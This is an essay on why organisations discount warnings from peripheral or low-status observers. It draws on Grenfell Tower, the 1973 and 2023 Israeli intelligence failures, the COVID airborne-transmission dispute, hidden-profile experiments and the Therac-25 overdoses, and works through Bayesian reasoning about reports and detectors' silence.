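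Guessing a stranger's weight for a dollar is also very different from hearing that a building may burn. When lives are at stake, someone with responsibility might listen more carefully, or might have more reason not to want to know. Still, if the result holds, having a more eminent person deliver a warning will not always help.

### What happens to a group that ignores another

These experiments measure single judgements. In *Epistemic advantage on the margin* (2022), the philosopher Jingyi Wu used computer simulations to study what happens when one group keeps ignoring another. The simulated people face a bandit problem, named after the slot machine. Each person repeatedly chooses between options with uncertain success rates, shares the results with their neighbours in a network and revises their beliefs. They tend to choose whatever currently looks best, so a run of bad luck can make everyone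 abandon a good option before they learn that it is good.

Wu divides the network into a dominant group and a marginalised group. The marginalised group learns from everyone's results, while the dominant group ignores or devalues the marginalised group's results. The dominant group ends up with less accurate beliefs than the marginalised group, because it has less evidence and spends longer on poor options.

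A marginalised group that the dominant group completely ignores does even better than a community in which everyone listens to everyone. Wu explains in *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* that a fully connected community can settle too quickly on the wrong answer after misleading early results. The dominant group learns more slowly when it ignores others, so it tries different options for longer, and the marginalised group can see the results.

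That advantage depends on the marginalised group having access to the dominant group's evidence. Kevin Zollman, a philosopher who comments on the model in the same symposium, notes that the model does not apply where exclusion also cuts people off from that evidence, for example by denying them education. Many peripheral observers lack this access. A company's customers, for instance, cannot read its internal test results. The model also assumes that ignored people keep reporting what they find, when in practice they may give up or be afraid to speak. Because it deals with repeated trials, it is a better guide to years of ignored complaints than to a single telephone call.

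### Grenfell Tower

Grenfell Tower was a 24-storey block of flats in west London. The borough council owned it, and the Kensington and Chelsea Tenant Management Organisation (TMO) ran it as the residents' landlord. On 14 June 2017 a kitchen fire spread to the building's combustible cladding and killed 72 people.

Seven months earlier, on 20 November 2016, the Grenfell Action Group had published a blog post entitled "Playing with fire!" Edward Daffarn, who lived in the tower, and Francis O'Connor wrote the blog. They predicted that only a catastrophe with serious loss of life would expose the TMO's failings, and thought it would most likely be a fire in a tower block. They cited frightening power surges at Grenfell in 2013, a 2015 fire at another TMO block (Adair Tower), and the lack of proper fire-safety instructions for residents.

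The public inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, describes years of growing distrust between the TMO and many residents. The TMO regarded some of them as "militant troublemakers" led on by a few activists, chiefly Daffarn, whose style it found offensive. The report accepts that mistrust existed on both sides, but concludes that the residents depended on the TMO for a safe home and that letting the relationship get so bad was a serious failure by the TMO, however irritating it found the complaints.

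The TMO may have ignored the tenants' correct warning partly because of its content, and not only because tenants had made it. The post did not mention the cladding, which was the main reason the fire spread as it did. The blog had also complained for years about many other things, and when a source raises the alarm often, each alarm is weaker evidence of danger. Yet anyone could easily have checked whether residents had proper fire instructions, even without believing that a catastrophe was coming.

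The post called the TMO a "mini-mafia", and managers who read that about themselves were unlikely to consider the fire instructions with an open mind. But the post's tone is hard to separate from the tenants' standing. Tenants who have complained for years without success are more likely to use angry language than board members, who can raise a worry quietly and expect an answer.

The TMO's response to the London Fire Brigade roughly indicates how it might have treated the same post under a fire engineer's name. The brigade had high standing, expertise and a formal tone, and it too had raised concerns about fire safety in the TMO's buildings. After the Adair Tower fire, it took enforcement action over flat doors that did not close by themselves. The inquiry found that the TMO's chief executive repeatedly failed to pass the brigade's concerns on to the board and the council. It also found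 that the council and the TMO had shown "persistent indifference to fire safety" from 2009 to 2017.

So a status discount cannot be the whole explanation, and may not be the main one. An organisation that was slow to respond to the fire brigade would probably have been slow to respond to a polite letter from a tenant. The TMO's view of Daffarn may still have done damage by giving staff a reason to treat each new complaint as part of a campaign. It would also be a case of testimonial injustice if it came from prejudice about social tenants and not just annoyance with particular people, but the inquiry's description of the relationship is consistent with either.

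### The case for using standing as a filter

An organisation that receives more reports than it can check has to choose among them, and the sender's standing is an easy way to do it. Suppose a safety office receives 200 reports a month and has time to check 20. Engineers send 20 of them, of which 30% are right, and the public sends 180, of which 2% are right. The office can expect to find six real dangers if it checks only the engineers' reports, but 0.4 if it checks 20 of the public's reports at random. A difference that large is a good reason to take standing into account.

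Knowing who sent a report also helps in judging it. *Understanding Bias in Peer Review* (Tomkins and Heavlin, 2017) recommends that journals and conferences seriously consider hiding authors' names, but acknowledges that this makes some conflicts of interest harder to detect. Similarly, if warnings about a product were anonymous, it would be harder to tell when one came from a competitor.

The filter misses real dangers even when it works as intended. In the example, the public's reports contain 3.6 real dangers a month, more than a third of the total, and the office never looks at any of them. It also never learns whether the public is right 2% of the time or 10%, because it has stopped collecting the evidence.

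The more serious weakness appears when the danger is new. The engineers' 30% comes from familiar kinds of fault. If a new kind of fault appears in people's homes, nobody has a record of spotting it, and the engineers may not be in a position to see it. Their general knowledge still helps, because someone who understands the system can rule out many false explanations. But a manager who assumes they keep the fifteenfold advantage that justified the filter is relying on their rank, because they have no record with faults of this kind.

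## The assumption that those in charge would already know

A manager who relies on engineers to spot a new kind of fault may also read something into their silence: if the fault were real, the engineers would have reported it. Ron Westrum called this kind of reasoning the fallacy of centrality. People at the centre of an organisation or a profession are used to hearing about whatever matters, so when they have not heard of something, they conclude that it is not happening. As an argument it has two premises and a conclusion:

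1. If this were happening, I would know about it.
2. I do not know about it.
3. So it is not happening.

The logic is valid, so "fallacy" is a slightly misleading name. When the argument fails, it is usually because the first premise is false. The premise holds only if the danger leaves traces that somebody is in a position to see, that person recognises and reports them, and nobody along the way drops or softens the report. People who assert the premise have often never checked whether these conditions are met.

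The second premise, "I do not know about it", becomes doubtful once a warning arrives, because somebody has now told the recipient that the thing is happening. The recipient can keep the premise only by discounting the warning, so it would be circular to discount the warning on the grounds that the thing is not happening.

The first premise is sometimes sound. A payroll office would know if nobody at the company had received last month's wages, because staff would complain within hours. If a stranger calls to say this happened, the office can reasonably disbelieve them.

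### What a detector's silence is worth

A detector here is any instrument, person or agency meant to raise the alarm. How much its silence should reassure anyone depends on the share of real dangers it catches. If it never gives false alarms, its silence multiplies the odds of danger by the share of real dangers it misses. If it does give false alarms, the multiplier is that share divided by the chance that it stays silent when there is no danger. This correction is small when false alarms are rare. The last column starts from a 10% chance that the danger is real.

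| Real dangers caught | Silence multiplies the odds by | A 10% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.6% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 5.3% |
| 10% | 0.9 | 9.1% |

Silence from the best of these detectors cuts the odds twentyfold and silence from the worst barely changes them, but both look the same to the person at the centre.

Suppose a peripheral observer reports a danger while the official detector gives no alarm. The observer's warnings have a likelihood ratio of 40, as in the earlier example, the danger has a prior probability of 0.1%, and the detector errs independently of the observer. If the detector catches 95% of real cases, the warning and the lack of an alarm together only double the odds of danger, raising its probability to about 0.2%. If the detector catches 10%, the probability is about 3.5%. Even a 0.2% probability would justify the engineer's $5,000 check.

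The absence of an alarm from several detectors is more reassuring than the absence of an alarm from one only if the detectors can fail separately. If five committees all rely on the same sensor, their silence is no more reassuring than one committee's.

*Getting information flow* (Westrum, 2016) describes a case in which the outsiders themselves wrongly assumed that those in charge would already know. British scientists in Antarctica found that the ozone layer above them was thinning. An American satellite, Nimbus 7, carried a sensor designed to measure this, and it seemed to show no thinning. The British team did not want to look stupid and withheld their data for three years. But the satellite had recorded the loss, and a computer on the ground had removed those readings. In other accounts, the software only flagged the low readings as suspect. When the British spoke up, the Americans went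 back to their data and found the hole.

### Sixteen years to recognise the battered child

Westrum drew the idea of the fallacy from the history of child abuse. In 1946 John Caffey, an American paediatric radiologist, described six infants who had bleeding around the brain and a total of 23 fractures in their arms and legs. The families reported no accident that could explain the fractures. Caffey thought injuries had caused them, and in one case he raised the possibility of deliberate ill-treatment, but he considered the evidence too weak to settle the question.

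Other doctors published similar cases in the 1950s. Still, *Social Hypervigilance in Abused Children*, a later study of how such children behave, credits a 1962 paper by the paediatrician Henry Kempe and four colleagues with first identifying "battered child syndrome". They had surveyed hospitals across the United States, 71 of which reported 302 cases, including 33 deaths.

Westrum attributes the delay to paediatricians' trust in their own judgement of parents. They saw these families regularly and thought they would know if a mother or father were dangerous. But most of what they knew about an injury came from the parents, and a parent who had broken a child's arm had a strong reason to say that the child had fallen. If paediatricians recognised only one violent parent in ten, their good impression of a parent was almost no evidence of innocence, as the bottom row of the table shows.

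A radiologist like Caffey was less central to the child's care but had better evidence. He could see several fractures at different stages of healing, which a single fall could not have produced, and he did not have to reconcile them with a pleasant conversation in the consulting room.

The fallacy is unlikely to explain all sixteen years. Some bone diseases also cause fractures, an accusation could ruin an innocent family, and doctors had no established procedure for reporting a parent. The problem also continued after the profession accepted that abuse was common. *Avoidable and unavoidable mistakes in child protection work*, an analysis of 45 inquiry reports, found one persistent error: social workers were slow to revise their judgements. It also found that 42% of the inquiries did not criticise the social workers, and argued that a child's death does not prove anyone incompetent.

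### Israel, October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel at about two in the afternoon on 6 October 1973, Yom Kippur, the holiest day of the Jewish year. Until early that morning Israel's high command had not expected a full-scale war, and even then it expected the attack at six in the evening. The government set up a commission of inquiry under the president of the Supreme Court, Shimon Agranat.

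The Agranat Commission (1974) put most of the blame on military intelligence and its "obdurate adherence" to a theory that officers called "the conception". The theory held that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep into Israel and paralyse its main airfields, and that Syria would not launch an all-out attack without Egypt. The commission found that the theory had in practice become obsolete.

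Lieutenant Benjamin Siman-Tov was an intelligence officer in Israel's Southern Command, which faced Egypt, and his job was to track enemy units. On 1 and 3 October 1973, shortly before the Yom Kippur War, he gave his superior, Lieutenant Colonel David Gedalia, documents that pointed to Egyptian preparations for war, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission*. Egypt was then holding a large exercise along the Suez Canal. Siman-Tov thought the exercise disguised preparations for an all-out assault, as Jones and Pinfold (2025) recount in *Israel and the Politics of Intelligence Failure on 7 October*. His reports contradicted the view at headquarters, and Gedalia did not pass them on.

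They probably would not have changed much if he had. Headquarters already had many warnings and good information about where the Egyptian and Syrian forces were. Siman-Tov mainly had a different interpretation of the facts to offer, but the research department had already settled on its own. It explained the Syrian deployment as defensive and the Egyptian one as an exercise like those of earlier years, although the commission noted that the size of the forces was unprecedented.

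People can fit a lot of contrary evidence into an explanation like this. An army about to attack and an army on a big exercise both move troops, tanks and bridging equipment to the front. Each new sighting therefore fitted an attack at least as well as an exercise and gave no reason to prefer the exercise theory, though an analyst could easily feel that each one confirmed that theory.

Eliyahu Zeira, Israel's director of military intelligence, had a reasonable defence. In testimony published in The Times of Israel's *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures*, he pointed out that Egypt had massed troops in 1971, in 1972 and in May 1973, each time for a drill. He said an officer who saw this a fourth time would take it as evidence of a drill.

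A crude rule that goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace gives the chance that the next case is dangerous, after n harmless cases in a row and with nothing else to go on, as 1/(n + 2). After three harmless build-ups, that is one in five. Zeira did have other things to go on, including the conception, so his estimate could reasonably have been lower. But the three drills alone were far too few to support the directorate's assessment, which it held until the last day, that the probability of war was "low" or even "lower than low".

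Zeira had also promised the army that he could always give enough warning of an all-out war for it to call up the reserves in an orderly way. His promise made the first premise of the fallacy a basis for national defence. The army drew up no detailed plan for holding both fronts with regular troops alone after a surprise attack, because it assumed it would know of any attack in advance. The commission found no grounds for such an absolute promise. Uri Bar-Joseph, a historian of the war quoted in Israel Hayom's *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening*, thinks the leaders' certainty that they would get at least 48 hours' warning explains the failure better than arrogance or complacency.

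Part of that certainty rested on "special means" in Egypt, probably listening devices, which were switched off. Menachem Digli, head of the intelligence collection department, testified that he had pressed Zeira all week to activate them and was told no, according to Israel Hayom's *IDF 'special devices' in Egypt turned off before 1973 war, documents show*.

Even a small doubt about whether a detector is on makes its silence much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. Suppose a minister is 90% sure that the devices are on, and that they would pick up 95% of real war preparations if they were. The chance of silence before a real war is then 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.145, so silence cuts the odds of war about sevenfold, instead of the twentyfold it would if the devices were certain to be on. Of that 0.145, 0.1 comes from the possibility that the devices are off, and only 0.045 from the possibility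 that they are on and miss something.

The commission had the benefit of hindsight, and Shlaim (1976) argues in *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates* that it focused on the signals that turned out to matter and paid too little attention to the many that had pointed the other way. Some of those were Arab deceptions, such as stories planted in a Lebanese newspaper about Soviet equipment rusting along the canal. Shlaim also blames the structure of Israeli intelligence. Only one body evaluated the evidence, so ministers never saw competing assessments and could not easily learn that the one they received was open to dispute.

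### Israel, October 2023

On 7 October 2023, Hamas fighters broke through the fence around Gaza, killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. The warnings had come from two groups of junior soldiers.

The first were the spotters, young women doing their military service who watched the border through surveillance cameras for changes in daily routine. Through the summer of 2023 they reported that Hamas men were training to destroy border posts and practising attacks on model tanks. One of them, Noa Melman, wrote three reports about unusual exercises close to the fence. According to Jones and Pinfold, career intelligence officers thought Hamas was training to keep up its fighters' skills and morale, and the senior intelligence officer of Southern Command dismissed the reports as alarmist. Hamas killed many of the spotters when it overran their bases.

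The other warnings came from an analyst in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications. Israeli reports call her V. Military intelligence had learned in 2018 of a Hamas plan for a mass invasion, which it code-named "Jericho Wall", and in May 2022 it obtained a detailed version. In July 2023 V reported on an exercise that closely followed the plan. According to The Jerusalem Post, fighters practised shooting down aircraft, occupying a kibbutz and overrunning a base, and used the same quotation from the Quran that appeared at the top of the plan. One officer called the scenario "totally imaginative" and wrote "In short, let's wait patiently", in a message quoted by The Independent.

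V kept trying, and shortly before the attack she wrote to the intelligence chief of the army's Gaza Division and others that it was "no longer a plan only on paper" (Hanauer and Connell, 2024, *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*).

Almost any armed group trains, so training alone is weak evidence of what it intends. The Quran quotation was stronger evidence, because it appeared in both the exercise and the captured plan, which is hard to explain unless Hamas was rehearsing that plan. But V's evidence was stronger on what Hamas could do than on whether or when it would do it. In July she reported that Hamas was building the capacity to attack, and an officer could have accepted all of her report and still thought an attack that autumn unlikely.

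Some people did take her warning seriously. Israel National News reports that one recipient replied, "I am totally shocked right now", and that the army's Gaza formation called the exercise another step towards the plan. They apparently lacked a way to turn that concern into a decision. According to testimony reported in Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'*, most senior officers who discussed the plan saw it as a framework for building up Hamas's forces, and only two or three relatively junior people in military intelligence, V among them, insisted Hamas could carry it out. The most extreme scenario Southern Command had prepared for involved several dozen attackers at six to eight points.

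Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff, said he first heard of the plan after the attack. He had run both military intelligence and Southern Command, so few people in Israel had better reason to assume they would know about it. When he visited Southern Command in January 2023, nobody briefed him on the plan.

### Were the warners ignored because of who they were?

Hanauer and Connell think so in part, and argue that a rigid hierarchy led officers to stifle dissent, especially from female sentries and analysts. Jones and Pinfold also suspect some bias against women and junior ranks, but warn against giving it too much weight. The history of the plan supports their caution. Jericho Wall was Hamas's own document, so its authority didn't depend on V or the spotters, yet officers had been calling it unrealistic or aspirational for years. The women's lower status may have made their reports easier to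 ignore, but the officers' beliefs about Hamas were enough to make them dismiss the same message from a better source.

That theory held that Hamas was content to govern Gaza and afraid of Israel's response. The military's inquiry into its intelligence failure, published in February 2025, concluded that the intelligence directorate looked for explanations that suited the prevailing story. Zitun's *How Hamas outsmarted Israel* quotes the inquiry's phrase "an illusion of certainty". The border was completely quiet in the 24 hours before the attack, and nobody treated this as suspicious. During the night, intelligence detected Israeli SIM cards being activated in Gaza, but Michigan Public (2025) reports that agents dismissed this because a similar number had been activated at the same time a year earlier. That single precedent was weaker grounds for dismissing a warning than the three Zeira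 could point to.

The theory also determined where intelligence services looked. In *7 October*, Bar (2024) explains that analysts' beliefs determine what collectors gather, and what they gather then confirms those beliefs. According to Ynet, the general staff thought rockets were the main threat from Gaza and directed most intelligence resources at them. The lack of intelligence about a ground invasion was therefore partly a result of not looking for it.

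Some writers trace the theory to political leaders. *Bringing Politics Back In* (2024) argues that these leaders' priorities reinforced the military's view when the two agreed, and that explanations based only on psychology and organisation miss this. Jones and Pinfold likewise say that intelligence officers deferred to the assumptions of Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, who wanted to contain Hamas rather than confront it. Accounts differ on how much Netanyahu knew of the plan. Jones and Pinfold had seen no evidence that anyone told the politicians about it, but Ynet later reported that it first came to Netanyahu's attention in 2018. The politics matter for the remedy because better handling of V's emails would have done little to change a policy that ministers did not want to revisit.

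### What fifty years had changed

| | 1973 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Prevailing theory | Egypt would wait for more air power | Hamas was deterred and wanted calm |
| What observers saw | Troops massing on the canal | Fighters rehearsing an invasion |
| Harmless explanation | An exercise | Training for skills and morale |
| Expected source of warning | Military intelligence and its listening devices | Military intelligence and its surveillance technology |
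| Junior dissenters | Siman-Tov | V and the spotters |

Israel had tried to learn from its 1973 intelligence failure. The Agranat Commission wanted ministers to hear more than one assessment. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Revisionist View of the Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War* credits commission member Yigael Yadin with proposing that the Mossad (the foreign intelligence service) and the foreign ministry have substantial research staffs of their own. Military intelligence also set up a devil's advocate unit to argue against its own assessments.

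Hanauer and Connell found, though, that the Mossad and the domestic security service, Shin Bet, produced little analysis of the threat from Gaza, which left military intelligence close to the monopoly it had in 1973. The Center for Israel Education (2025) notes that three of the military's main findings about 2023 repeated the Agranat Commission's findings about 1973.

The reports travelled further than Siman-Tov's. V's messages reached several officers, and the spotters' reports reached the regional command. The failure was now in getting the right people to believe the reports and act on them, rather than in getting the reports to them. According to Ynet, the army also made a late attempt to test its assumptions. In the weeks before the attack, "red teams" re-examined its view of Hamas, and at the end of September they reported that they largely agreed with it. *IDF admits grave failures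 ahead of October 7 Hamas attacks* (Krämer, 2025) reports the inquiry's finding that nobody had discussed the question "what if we're wrong?", which is not quite right if Ynet's account is accurate.

The army was also slow to examine how it had handled the warnings. Its first investigations did not cover what happened to the intelligence on Jericho Wall. *Ex-general to lead probe into IDF's handling of intel* (Fabian, 2025) reported only in November 2025 that a retired general, Roni Numa, would lead a panel on it. In July 2026, Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026) quoted Numa as saying, "We failed to realize that we did not understand Hamas." He was also shocked that some serious people in the intelligence units had thought speech-to-text software could replace listeners who knew Arabic and the culture behind it.

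It is uncertain whether junior soldiers now find it easier to speak up. *Israel is repeating failures that led to October 7, report warns* (Gordon and Rubinstein, 2026) describes a report by victims' families in which lookouts say their warnings are still being silenced. Their testimony suggests that replacing commanders has not been enough to end the problem, but it does not show how common the problem is, because the families are campaigning for change and chose whom to quote.

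### COVID-19 and the word "airborne"

In the Israeli cases, junior people disagreed with their superiors. In the dispute over how COVID-19 spreads, eminent scientists in one discipline disagreed with the authorities in another. Few of these scientists ran the risks of Li Wenliang, the Wuhan eye doctor whom police reprimanded for warning colleagues about the new disease, but they were outsiders to the specialists who wrote the public-health advice.

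On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) declared that the virus was not airborne, except during certain medical procedures, and that saying otherwise was misinformation. It said the virus spread through large droplets, which fall to the ground near the infected person, and through contaminated surfaces. In July the physicist Lidia Morawska and the physician Donald Milton published an appeal, backed by 239 scientists, for health authorities to recognise that people could also catch it by breathing in aerosols, much smaller particles that float in the air. Keeping a distance and washing hands help against droplets, but people indoors also need ventilation and well-fitting masks to protect them from aerosols, even when they sit far apart.

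Jimenez, Marr and colleagues (2022), in *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission*, attribute the resistance to an overcorrection. For most of history people blamed disease on bad air, and that belief had obstructed John Snow when he argued in 1854 that cholera spread through water. Charles Chapin, an American public health official, was still fighting it in 1910, when he argued that diseases hardly ever spread through the air and that contact and droplets mattered far more. His view became orthodoxy, and for about fifty years health experts thought airborne spread was negligible or minor for every major respiratory disease, until researchers demonstrated in 1962 that tuberculosis was airborne.

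In a related history published in 2021, Katherine Randall and colleagues found a more specific error. Health authorities had long treated particles larger than 5 micrometres as droplets that fall quickly. The figure seems to have come from research on which particles can reach deep into the lungs, not which ones stay in the air. Much larger particles can float long enough to cross a room.

Here too, evidence against the droplet theory could be made to fit it. People mostly caught COVID-19 from someone nearby, which doctors took as a sign that droplets spread it. But aerosols are also most concentrated close to the person who breathes them out, so infection at close range does little to distinguish the two explanations. According to Jimenez and colleagues, before the pandemic experts widely accepted a disease as airborne only if it clearly infected people who were not in the same room as the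 infected person. That test catches only the most obvious airborne diseases, so a disease that fails it may still be airborne.

The authorities' position was more defensible in 2020 than it looks now. That July, Michael Klompas and colleagues argued that each early COVID-19 patient infected two or three others on average, against as many as 18 for measles, which everyone agrees is airborne. This was evidence for the authorities' view, though it also fits a virus that is airborne but less infectious than measles. Shortages of protective equipment and the cost of better ventilation may also have made officials reluctant. The history by Jimenez and colleagues is not a neutral account, because several of them, including Morawska, had been on one side of the dispute, though later evidence has largely supported them.

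The WHO changed its position gradually. It first conceded that airborne spread was possible but unlikely, then promoted ventilation in November 2020 without explaining why. In April 2021 it said that aerosols were important but still did not use the word "airborne". It added that word to one of its web pages in December. In April 2024 it published new terminology, abandoning the 5-micrometre boundary and describing "infectious respiratory particles" of all sizes that spread "through the air".

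The WHO's initial belief did less harm than the certainty of its first statement. If it had said in March 2020 that droplets seemed to be the main route of transmission and that nobody could yet rule out aerosols, it could have recommended opening windows straight away, an easy precaution that didn't require settling the question.

### Telling sound confidence from the fallacy

Nobody can interpret evidence, such as a radar echo or a line of tanks, without some theory of what usually causes it. An analyst with no expectations would have to treat every troop movement as a possible sign of war. Analysts also had some reason to trust the conception. In the spring of 1973 Israel raised its state of alert, at considerable expense, while Zeira held that war was unlikely, and he was right. An officer who followed the alarms that May would have been wrong, even though the alarms in October were correct.

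So holding a theory, or disbelieving a report that contradicts it, cannot in itself be a mistake. Shlaim recommends stating the theory's assumptions explicitly, so that people notice when the facts no longer fit. The conception did well by this standard, because the condition it depended on, Egypt's air power, was explicit. The weakness was that nobody in authority seriously asked whether Egypt's leaders might have dropped that condition and decided on a smaller war, which is roughly what they had done.

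A stricter test is to write down what the theory rules out before the next report comes in. In 2022 an Israeli officer who thought Jericho Wall was only an aspiration could have listed what Hamas would not do if that were true. The list might well have included a full rehearsal of the plan. After V's report, it was too easy to decide that a rehearsal was what one would expect from a group with aspirations.

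An organisation also needs evidence that its detector works before it can be confident that silence means safety. The payroll office knows that missing wages cause complaints, because it has seen this happen whenever a payment was late. Where real cases are rare, an organisation can have staff stage realistic dangers without telling the people on watch, and count how many they report. Such tests tend to overstate the catch rate, because their designers can stage only dangers they have thought of. For an entirely new kind of danger, nobody can say whether the catch rate is nearer 95% or 10%. Someone who thinks the two rates equally likely should only roughly halve the odds of danger when no warning comes.

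## Scattered reports that nobody combines

A danger can also go unrecognised because several people each notice part of it but nobody notices enough to recognise it. The British sociologist Barry Turner thought that many large disasters begin this way. In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976), he examined the public inquiries into three of them: a coal tip that slid onto a school at Aberfan in Wales, a collision between a train and a road transporter at Hixon in Staffordshire, and a fire at a leisure centre on the Isle of Man.

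Turner called the time before such a disaster the incubation period. During this period, which can last for years, "discrepant" events pile up that do not fit what the organisation believes about its hazards and precautions. Each event is small enough to have an ordinary explanation, and often a different person knows about each one. Then something sets off the disaster and shows how the events were connected.

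Turner was interested in events that people had missed or misread, and did not count warnings they had recognised and then handled badly, according to *Barry Turner*, a retrospective on his work. Sometimes people had dismissed complaints from outsiders, and sometimes they had concentrated on a "decoy", a more visible problem that drew attention away from a bigger one. Choo (2008), in *Organizational disasters*, reports that Turner later extended the work to 84 British accident reports published over eleven years and found that the relevant information had often been available to somebody.

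### Why a meeting may not be enough

An obvious remedy is to bring together the people who each hold part of the information. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) tested how well this works. Groups of four students were asked to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight attractive attributes, while B and C had four each. All three had four unattractive ones.

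In one condition, every student read all the information. In the other two, the researchers divided it so that each group had all of it between them, but each student read only two of A's good points and all four of A's bad ones. In one of these conditions B looked best to everyone, and in the other B looked best to half the group and C to the other half. Psychologists now call this arrangement a hidden profile, because nobody can see the best choice from their own information.

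| What the students read | Students preferring A before discussion | Groups choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 67% | 83% of 18 |
| Parts, favouring B | 25% | 24% of 21 |
| Parts, split between B and C | 21% | 12% of 17 |

Stasser and Titus had warned the students that others in the group might know things they did not, but the warning made little difference. The researchers had also expected disagreement between supporters of B and C to bring out more of the facts about A, but it did not. Only seven groups with divided information chose A, and each happened to include at least two students who had preferred A from the start.

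Part of the explanation is that a fact is more likely to come up when more people know it. If each student has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all four has a 76% chance of coming up (1 − 0.7⁴), while a fact known to one has only a 30% chance. People also tend to argue for the option they already prefer, so the facts against it are less likely to come up.

Choosing a student president is partly a matter of taste, and the "best" candidate was only the one with more of the attributes that other students had rated highly. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* later used a murder mystery instead, and groups did better when they believed that their clues were sufficient to identify the culprit. Someone who holds one piece of a warning usually has no reason to believe that the group's combined information is sufficient to identify the danger.

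### What a second report is worth

Combining reports can change a recipient's conclusion completely. In the earlier example, one warning with a likelihood ratio of 40 raised the probability of danger from 0.1% to about 3.9%, which is odds of 40 to 999. Each further independent warning multiplies the odds by 40 again:

- Two reports: 40/999 × 40 = 1,600/999, or about 62%.
- Three reports: 1,600/999 × 40 = 64,000/999, or about 98%.

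If the three reports go to three different offices, each office sees only one, and on that evidence the danger is 96% likely to be imaginary. Each office can reasonably disbelieve its own report, even though the three reports together are close to conclusive.

Managers often use a rough version of this calculation. Martin, McKee and Dixon-Woods (2015), in *Beyond metrics?*, interviewed 107 people involved in quality and safety in England's National Health Service. The interviewees tended to suspect that a single complaint was a one-off, and to believe a problem was real after hearing about it from several sources. This sensible approach works only if the same person hears more than one of the complaints.

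The calculation also depends heavily on the reports being independent. Suppose there is some chance that the second reporter is just repeating the first. Otherwise, the second reporter has looked separately and is as reliable as before, raising an alarm in 80% of cases where there is a problem and 2% of cases where there isn't.

| Chance that the second report is a copy | Likelihood ratio of the second report | Probability of danger after both |
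|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 62% |
| 10% | 6.9 | 22% |
| 25% | 3.2 | 11% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 6.6% |
| 100% | 1 | 3.9% |

A 10% chance that one report copies the other removes most of the benefit of having a second report. Two independent false alarms would coincide in only 1 in 2,500 harmless situations, so even a small chance of copying makes it the more likely reason that two false reports agree. The copying need not be deliberate, since two people may have read the same news story, relied on the same faulty instrument or spoken to the same witness. A recipient should therefore ask each reporter what they saw and how they found out.

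How much a second report means also depends on how many people could have reported. If 10,000 people use a harmless product and 2% of them raise a false alarm, the maker will receive 200 reports, so the second one is almost no evidence of a problem. This is why regulators screen large databases of reports statistically. Two reports of serious burns from the users of just eleven machines are much stronger evidence.

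### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed what happened from lawsuits and regulators' files. (Clark Turner, the co-author, is a different person from the sociologist.)

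The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons and deeper ones with X-rays, which it produced by firing a beam about 100 times stronger at a target. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong place, it could badly burn a patient in less than a second. The previous model had separate electrical and mechanical safeguards against this, but AECL relied largely on software for the Therac-25. AECL installed eleven of the machines, five in the United States and six in Canada.

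The first known accident was at a hospital in Marietta, Georgia, on 3 June 1985. A woman told the technician, "You burned me", and the technician replied that this was not possible. About two weeks later the hospital's physicist, Tim Still, noticed a matching burn on her back, as if something had gone through her. He later estimated that she had received 15,000 to 20,000 rads, when a normal treatment was about 200. Still asked AECL whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without first spreading it out. Three days later AECL's engineers called back and said it could not. The patient lost a breast and the use of her arm, and she sued AECL that autumn.

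In July a machine in Hamilton, Ontario, stopped five seconds into a treatment and displayed "no dose". The operator was used to harmless stoppages and pressed the key to proceed four times. The patient suffered a severe radiation injury to her hip. AECL sent an engineer but could not reproduce the fault. It blamed a switch that sensed the turntable's position, redesigned the switch assembly, and told hospitals that this had made the machine safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", or a factor of 100,000. Its letter to American users did not mention that anyone had been hurt. The switch was probably a decoy in Barry Turner's sense, since Leveson and Clark Turner think software caused this accident too.

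The third patient, in Yakima, Washington, developed a burn with parallel stripes in December 1985. The staff considered whether her chemotherapy had caused it, and X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. At the end of January they wrote to AECL, which replied with two pages of technical reasons why the machine could not have caused the burn, and added that there had "apparently been no other instances of similar damage". The staff were also impressed by the claimed hundred-thousandfold improvement in safety. They put the burn down to "cause unknown".

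On 21 March 1986 an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays, then corrected it to "e" for electrons. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a dose far below the one she had ordered, so she pressed the key to proceed. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up from the table when the second dose hit him. She could not see or hear him, because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken.

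Two AECL engineers tested the machine for a day without reproducing the fault and suggested an electrical problem. The centre's physicist, Fritz Hager, said he asked them about other overdoses and they told him AECL knew of none. An independent firm found no electrical problem, and the centre put the machine back into use on 7 April.

Four days later the same operator made the same correction for another patient and got the same message. The patient said he felt "fire" on the side of his face. He died three weeks later, and the first Tyler patient died that summer.

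### What reproducing the fault achieved

Hager took the machine out of service and worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. After many attempts they got Malfunction 54 to appear, and worked out that it depended on how fast she typed. The software took about eight seconds to set the magnets that steered the beam, and it could miss a correction made within that time. The turntable then moved to the position for electrons while other settings stayed as they were for X-rays. AECL's engineer rang the next day to say he could not reproduce the error, because he typed more slowly than an experienced operator. Hager explained how quickly he had to type, and the engineer then got a similar fault on AECL's own machine.

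The hospitals had been raising the possibility of an overdose for ten months, and AECL could always answer that it knew the machine better. That answer stopped mattering once Hager, a physicist in Texas, gave instructions for reproducing the fault. Anyone with a Therac-25 could follow them and see the fault, even if they doubted him or thought an overdose very unlikely. Within two days of the accident, AECL had itself measured the dose at 25,000 rads.

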